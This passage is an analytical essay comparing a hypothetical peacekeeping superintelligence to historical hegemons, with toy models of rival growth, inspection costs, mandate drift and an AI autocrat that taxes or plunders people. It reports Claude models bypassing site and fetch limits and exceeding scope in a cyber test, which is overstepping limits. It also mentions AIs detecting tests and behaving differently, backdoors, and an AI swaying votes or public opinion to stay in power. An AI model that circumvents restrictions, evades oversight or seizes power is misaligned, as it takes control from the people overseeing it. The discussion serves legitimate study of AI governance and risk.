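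One response is a constitution, which *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues works by making power harder to abuse. It cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could block one another. Neyman suggests a similar arrangement in which one AI system would decide how to keep the peace, a second would check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would act. Rost's analysis suggests a limit to this, because people would still have to know whether the second system was checking properly.

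The objection is right about the AI's relation to states once it is in place, but the theory still has two uses. Governments would have to create the AI under anarchy, with no one to enforce their promises. Suppose an honest night watchman is worth 10 each to the United States and China, and one that is secretly loyal to the other side is worth −40 to the victim. If refusing the deal is worth 0, each government should accept only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the AI is honest. If refusing means a dangerous race worth −10, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. Fear of the race makes agreement easier, but the two governments are still in an assurance game like the one over the patrol fleet.

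Neyman hopes they can gain the necessary trust by watching the AI's training for backdoors, hidden instructions that somebody could trigger later. Testing the finished system would not be enough because, as Rendall and colleagues note, leading AI systems can often detect when people are testing them and sometimes behave differently.

The theory also still applies to whatever the AI leaves alone. A peacekeeping AI would have authority over states only in matters of war, so they would still have no authority above them in trade or finance. Stopping a banking panic would still require a lender of last resort, so the collapse of 1931 is as relevant to that world as to ours. The links between functions would also matter, because Neyman's AI could stop an invasion but would have no mandate to relieve the slump that brought the invaders to power.

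### Watson's range

It is easier to place a minimal singleton and a hegemon if we treat anarchy and hierarchy as a matter of degree. Adam Watson, a British diplomat and international relations theorist, arranged historical systems of states on a range from complete independence to complete empire. Costa Buranelli (2023) notes in *Beyond the pendulum* that Watson mostly wrote of a spectrum, though scholars remember him for comparing history to a pendulum. Watson regarded both ends of the range as theoretical, because every known system has fallen between them.

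| Position | What the centre controls |
|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing, because states accept no superior |
| Hegemony | Relations between states, but not how each one governs itself |
| Dominion | Some internal affairs as well, though the communities keep their own governments |
| Empire | Everything, through direct administration |

According to *Essays on English School of International Relations* (2011), Watson associated sovereignty, the balance of power and non-intervention with the independent end, and intervention, conditions on aid and the special responsibilities of great powers with positions towards the other. By these signs, the United States after 1945 was a hegemon among its allies and sometimes went further, as when it occupied Japan and rewrote its constitution.

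The night watchman's main duty, preventing invasions, would count as hegemony because invasions concern relations between states. Its supporting functions would count as dominion. To prevent rival superintelligences, it would have to decide what companies inside each country may build, and to prevent a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, it would have to judge how a country governs itself. It would stay well short of empire, since it would not run schools, courts or hospitals.

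Watson's range measures how much the centre actually controls. It is a weaker guide to how much the centre could control if it chose to, and a hegemon and a singleton differ much more in that respect. A hegemon would run out of soldiers if it tried to administer every country. Because a singleton would not have this limit, only its mandate would keep it from moving towards the imperial end of the range.

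The night watchman would also depend on consent differently from a hegemon. *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* presents hegemony as a possible institution among states, similar to the recognized role of the great powers, and stresses that it is consensual. The night watchman would need the major powers' consent to come into existence, but after that it could do its job without anyone's consent. Governments that changed their minds could retire it only if the major powers agreed.

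Some of Neyman's alternatives would be closer to the independent end. An AI that kept the peace only through diplomacy would be a mediator, not a singleton. He also considers two night watchmen, an American one overseeing most of the world and a Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies. That would bring back anarchy between the two AIs, and Neyman admits it leaves open what happens if they disagree about Taiwan.

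### A dominant state or a dominant AI

Writers often mean different things by AI dictatorship. Andy Hall, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), distinguishes a company that becomes too powerful for any government to regulate from a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible. Two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, were worried about the company when they wrote in 2017 that Elon Musk could become a dictator "if he chose to" by controlling the company with the most advanced AI. People are still in charge in both cases, whereas nobody gives orders to an AI that is itself dominant.

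A state made dominant by AI would still be much like a hegemon. It would have voters or factions, companies that wanted tariffs, and a national interest in how it treated the rest of the world. Gilpin's and Krasner's reasoning about why a powerful state might prefer an open order would apply to it, and so would the evidence that domestic politics can override that preference. The main difference from earlier hegemons would be that no rival could check it.

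Domestic politics might not survive the change, though. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sent the army to capture the data centres, the AI could defeat the army. This scenario depends on the AI obeying whoever runs it, even when the orders are illegal. If it does, the country that won the race might soon be a hegemon only in name, with one official or a small group in control.

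The night watchman is meant to be an AI that is itself dominant and takes no orders outside its mandate. But people have to build it, and they may not want to give up control. One commenter thought that either a coalition of powers or a single country with a temporary lead could launch it. If a single country did, other governments would have little reason to distinguish the AI from that country.

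The AI would show its independence most clearly by restraining its builder. If the United States built a night watchman and a later president sent troops to seize Greenland, the AI would have to disable American weapons as readily as it would disable Russian ones at the Polish border. An American government that expected this might not build the AI, and Denmark would have no safe way to find out beforehand whether it would stop American troops.

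## Would an AI with a narrow mandate be more stable than a hegemon?

A night-watchman AI could be stable in three senses. It could stay dominant, its mandate could stay narrow, and it could keep doing its job well. Institutions have often achieved some of these without the others.

The Praetorian Guard began with a narrow mandate to protect the Roman emperor. It was also the strongest armed force in the city of Rome. It kept that dominance, but its mandate widened as it began to use its position to choose emperors. In AD 193 it murdered one and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

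In the early 1930s, nobody challenged the Federal Reserve's control of the dollar, and it kept to a short list of tasks, but it let the American money stock fall by a third. The mixed courts that tried slave ships also kept to a narrow mandate and did careful work, but they had no power over captains who changed flags.

When scholars write that a hegemon has declined, they usually mean that it has lost its dominance. A superintelligent AI would have advantages over a state in staying dominant, but most of the ways it could do so would widen its mandate, and a few would make it worse at its job.

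### Rivals that grow faster

Other states took decades to catch up with earlier hegemons, but AI systems may improve much faster than economies grow. If the night watchman starts out sixteen times as capable as its best rival and doubles its capability every year, while the rival doubles every six months, the rival catches up in four years.

| Year | Night watchman | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
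| 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 8 times |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 2 times |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | None |

The night watchman's lead halves every year and is gone after four, even though the night watchman is by then sixteen times as capable as it was at the start. It would have to act before the lead is gone. If it can disarm a rival safely only while it is at least four times as capable as the rival, it has two years to do so.

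Improving somewhat faster would only delay the point at which a rival catches up. If the night watchman doubled every eight months instead of every twelve, the rival would still catch up after eight years. To keep its lead permanently, the AI has to improve as fast as the fastest project it permits, or limit that project to the AI's own pace.

Holding rivals back gets harder every year. After ten years, a project whose capability doubled every year would be about a thousand times as capable, and one whose capability doubled every six months would be about a million times as capable. Governments that accepted the limit would be giving up more and more, and anyone who secretly broke it would have more to gain. The AI would have to inspect projects more and more closely to enforce the same rule. It could avoid some of this by improving itself, but that takes chips, electricity and money, and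 it changes the system that the treaty's signatories inspected and approved.

The illustration depends on both systems having room to grow. If progress slowed for everyone near some physical limit, a large early lead might last, but nobody knows where such a limit would be.

### The cost of keeping watch

Gilpin's hegemons weakened because the cost of their position grew faster than their income. A narrow mandate would spare the AI some of these costs. For example, the AI would not issue the world's money, so it would not face the Triffin dilemma.

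The AI's labour would also be cheap. Commenters on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay about whether one company or country could use AI to become dominant, point out that copies of the same AI can probably coordinate much better than different people can. Large organizations have tended to become hard to manage partly because their members don't trust one another or want the same things. A Roman governor could enrich himself at the emperor's expense, but a copy with the same goals as the original would have no reason to. The copies would also share the same faults, so if one mistook a vaccine laboratory for a weapons laboratory, the others would probably make the same mistake.

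A rough calculation suggests that the main difficulty would be intrusiveness rather than money. Say the AI begins with 10,000 sites and inspects each for $1,000 a year, or $10 million in all. Each year the cost of an inspection halves, but better algorithms triple the number of places where somebody could build a dangerous system, so the total bill grows by half. After ten years it is about $580 million, roughly a tenth of what the United Nations spends on peacekeeping. By then the AI is inspecting 590 million sites, many of which must be people's homes.

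A night-watchman AI would also need funding, which would give the governments that paid for it a hold over it, much as Parliament had over Charles I of England. In the 1630s, Charles ruled without Parliament partly by collecting *ship money*, a levy that coastal areas had traditionally paid for naval defence and that he extended to inland counties in peacetime. In 1640 he needed more than such levies could raise, for a war against the Scots, and had to summon Parliament again. But one large contributor might cripple the AI by refusing to pay. If the AI earned its own money by doing business, as Neyman suggests, nobody could cut off its funding, but it would be competing with companies that it also had the power to inspect.

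### A change of will

An AI would not tire of leadership or have voters who preferred lower taxes. But the governments with the right to retire it could change their minds, and the AI's own goals could change.

Under Neyman's proposal, the major powers can retire the night watchman only by agreement. Suppose there are two major powers, and in any year each has a 5 per cent chance of having a government that wants to retire it. An arrangement that depended on one of them would last twenty years on average. If both had to want to end it in the same year, and their politics were independent, it would last an average of 400 years. The same rule would make it very hard to remove an AI that was doing its job badly, especially if its mistakes favoured one of the two powers.

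The AI's goals are most at risk when it replaces itself with a better version. If it does this every month, and each new version has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the mandate, the mandate has only a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If each version's chance is 99.99 per cent, the ten-year figure rises to almost 99 per cent. A very capable AI might check its successors that reliably, but nobody can yet measure the error rate for such a system.

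Current AI systems do not reliably stay within the limits people set for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. In most cases the model could not finish its task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The company found minimal real-world impact and thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some cases. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that it has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In a British government test of hacking ability, with the usual cyber safeguards off, a Claude model went beyond the intended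 scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Training can reduce such behaviour, but the improvement may not carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test, and the models behaved better on the test but not in separate audits. Training models to advise people who faced dilemmas carried over better and took about a twenty-eighth as much data. However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

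These models' failures resemble what happened at Lagos, where the British consuls treated removing obstacles to their task as part of the task. The models did much the same when the obstacle was a login token or a fee. However, the models are far from superintelligent, and better training may solve the problem.

### When a dominant AI would take only part

Earlier hegemons had most reason to plunder their partners when they expected to lose their position soon. An AI that expected to last would have less reason to do so. Olson explained in 1993 why expecting to last matters by comparing two kinds of bandit. A *roving bandit* takes everything he finds, because the next one would take whatever he left. A *stationary bandit* controls a territory and takes a regular share of what people produce. He also keeps other bandits out, since he gains when his subjects produce more. Olson's example was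 Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects seem to have preferred his taxes to the raids of roving gangs.

The same reasoning explains the rational autocrat in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025). His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people have, such as zinc. Nobody can punish or escape it. In each period it can buy zinc, tax people, or steal everything.

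It never buys, because taxing is cheaper. If it taxes, it gets T in every period. If it steals, it gets a larger amount, S, once. After that it gets only a small amount, s, because people stop producing what they can't keep. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is worth T ÷ (1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

Suppose people produce 100 a period and the AI can take 40 of it without discouraging them. If it stole all 100, they would produce 10 a period afterward. The AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

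Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He also considers an AI that will have only one chance to take anything. In that case, people can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. The AI will pay if it is patient enough and the zinc is worth more to it than ignoring people. He adapted this argument from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

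Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the assumption that people would produce something worth taking. This is the principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving some tasks to others. The AI might mine zinc better than people do, but it could gain more by using its computing power to design machines.

Comparative advantage shows that people would have something useful to do, but not that their work would be worth the land and energy they need. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

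A more patient AI might even be worse for people. If the AI could spend 200 now on robots that raised its income from 40 to 60 a year from next year on, the extra income would be worth 380 at a discount factor of 0.95 but only 80 at 0.8. Only the patient AI would buy the robots, and it would then have no reason to leave people the means to keep producing. Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

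His model also allows for slavery, as he accepts. A patient owner would feed and educate its slaves and treat their illnesses as far as this raised their output. So if a night-watchman AI's training failed and the AI began to pursue its own enrichment, it would no longer have a narrow mandate, but self-interest might prevent the worst outcome and the AI could stay dominant indefinitely.

An honest night watchman might still keep accumulating resources, because resources help with almost any task. A cap on what it may own would address this. Thompson notes that rulers sometimes bind themselves to a fixed tax so that their subjects will invest more, and an AI might do the same. But a cap low enough to reassure people might not leave the AI with enough to stay ahead of its rivals.

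### Consent

Gilpin and Ikenberry disagreed about how much a hegemon depends on consent. An AI with its own robots would depend on consent less than any human ruler has. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of a new government. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the city. He gave up within a week. *liberty by design* treats this kind of refusal as the ultimate check on power, because an institution fails if people choose to leave it. That check no longer exists once machines do the institution's work.

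An unpopular night watchman could therefore remain dominant, but it would probably do its job less well. A laboratory technician who hated it might help a suspicious colleague hide instead of reporting him. The AI could earn trust by explaining its decisions and compensating people it had wrongly searched. This would widen the mandate slightly, since somebody would have to hear complaints and set the payments.

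It could also try to change people's minds directly. Bostrom includes mind control among the technologies that might keep a singleton stable forever. Persuasion is milder, but an AI that managed public opinion to protect its reputation would still be doing far more than preventing invasions. If it was good at this, opinion polls would no longer show whether people really accepted it.

### Coalitions against it

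*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* describes a race between a would-be hegemon and everyone it threatens. The would-be hegemon reaches *escape velocity* if its power becomes self-sustaining before the others can recognize the danger, coordinate and respond. The essay cites Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan as states that succeeded while they moved quickly and fell to coalitions after they slowed down. A ten-year transition to superintelligence would be less likely to produce a hegemon than a sudden one.

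Coalitions can fail even when they have time to form. European states formed seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, starting in 1792, but the early ones lost on the battlefield and their members made separate peaces. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame their hostility to fight Germany together, though only after Germany had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States.

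A night watchman would be most vulnerable to a coalition just before its launch, when governments left out of the treaty could still attack the data centres. Afterwards, it could stop a coalition only if it noticed one in time. A coalition can grow faster than any single project, because states become stronger as soon as they pool their computers. An AI determined to stay dominant would therefore have reason to watch alliances and talks between governments, as well as laboratories.

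The AI would also have to decide which opposition was legitimate. A secret meeting of diplomats about retiring it by the proper procedure might look much like a meeting about attacking it. Human rulers have often confused opposition with treason, and an AI guarding against a hostile coalition could make the same mistake even if it didn't seek power.

### A singleton that does not die

The most optimistic case for permanent dominance is that nobody would want to challenge the AI. A speculative 2026 post, *freeing thucydides*, develops this idea and credits it to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Its title refers to the *Thucydides trap*, the danger of war between a rising power and a declining one, which is named after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

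The post describes two routes out of the trap. AI could speed up growth so much that one country outgrows the rest, or the rivals could let their AIs negotiate an agreement to give up all their weapons to a common enforcer. Both routes end with a singleton that, unlike earlier hegemons, "does not die and faces no external rivals".

The second route starts from a standard argument about war. In a simple example, two powers dispute something worth 100. The stronger would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. War is then worth 55 on average to the stronger and 15 to the weaker, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger between 55 and 85. They may still fight because each hides its real strength, or because a power that grows later could break the agreement. An enforcer that held the weapons could make the division permanent.

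For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. Every major power prefers some settlement to fighting.
2. AI systems can negotiate the settlement and make sure nobody has sabotaged the enforcer.
3. Leaders trust those systems enough to give up their weapons.
4. The enforcer keeps to the agreed rules indefinitely.

The post makes a good case for the first. Even rivals with incompatible goals would prefer a lottery weighted by their strength to a destructive war. The exception would be a power that valued its enemy's losses for their own sake, which the post describes as far-fetched.

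On sabotage, the post accepts that nobody can tell how an AI will behave by inspecting its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. It suggests that rival AIs could train the enforcer together or keep it in joint custody, and that the parties would need only enough certainty to make the agreement better than the alternative. Leaders might trust the result because AIs would already be running much of their armies and economies. The last condition, that an AI could come with strong guarantees of following fixed rules, has the least support. The post treats it as plausible, but the evidence from present systems gives little reason to count on it yet.

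One commenter replied that higher stakes could make uncertainty about losing intolerable, so that the rivals fight before they can agree, and wanted an argument that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises the risk of one side taking everything. The post acknowledges that fast change makes promises harder to keep and that one power might gain a decisive advantage during negotiations, but it doesn't settle whether agreement or a decisive advantage would come first.

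The mandate described in the post wouldn't necessarily be narrow either. According to the post, small agreements would grow into more comprehensive ones, which the parties could extend to cultural change if they wanted to. In this scenario, the settlement would also serve whoever held power when it was made. If the negotiating AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could take everything for themselves and make that permanent.

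### Losing correction from outside

Bad governments have sometimes improved because a ruler died, which could not happen under a ruler that does not die. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that released about 1.2 million prisoners.

Bostrom lists several other ways a world of many states limits the damage one of them can do, and history has examples of each. Other states may overtake a badly run country, as South Korea overtook the North. They may invade it, as Vietnam did when it ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979. People may leave, as about 3 million left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Ideas and techniques may arrive from abroad, and a successful neighbour may serve as a model. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, just before he began to open China's economy. None of these would work against a bad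 singleton, because it would have no neighbours.

A commenter on *freeing thucydides* sees an advantage in weaker competition, arguing that competition favours whatever survives, which may not be what people want, and that deliberate agreements could produce a better future. This is a fair point about arms races, but it is less persuasive about government, because competition has also exposed mistakes that the people in charge would not admit.

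Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it. A narrow mandate would do this almost automatically, by leaving schools, taxes and constitutions to national governments. Countries could still learn from one another, and people could still move away from bad ones. One check on bad governments would weaken, because the AI would forbid invasions like Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings. The AI would have to stop such killings itself.

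The AI would have no competitor at its own job. Suppose it closed a hundred laboratories a year and no engineered pandemic occurred. People couldn't tell from this whether all hundred had been dangerous or only one. Today they can compare how two countries regulate their laboratories and see whether the stricter one is safer. With a single world regulator, they would have no such comparison, and the AI could do its job badly for a long time before anyone could prove it.

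One remedy is a mandate that expires unless people renew it. In 1816 Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States, an early central bank, a twenty-year charter. President Andrew Jackson thought the bank had too much power and vetoed its renewal in 1832. The federal charter ran out in 1836, and a banking panic followed in 1837. Historians still disagree about how much the end of the bank contributed to the panic. The country had no central bank again until 1913.

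A renewal clause would let people end a mandate that had gone wrong, but they could also end one that was working, and the AI would again depend on the kind of domestic politics that has weakened hegemons. The AI would also have a reason to influence the vote, and a superintelligence would probably do so more effectively than Nicholas Biddle, the president of the Second Bank. Biddle paid for pamphlets and lent money to newspaper editors and congressmen, but still failed to get the bank's charter renewed.
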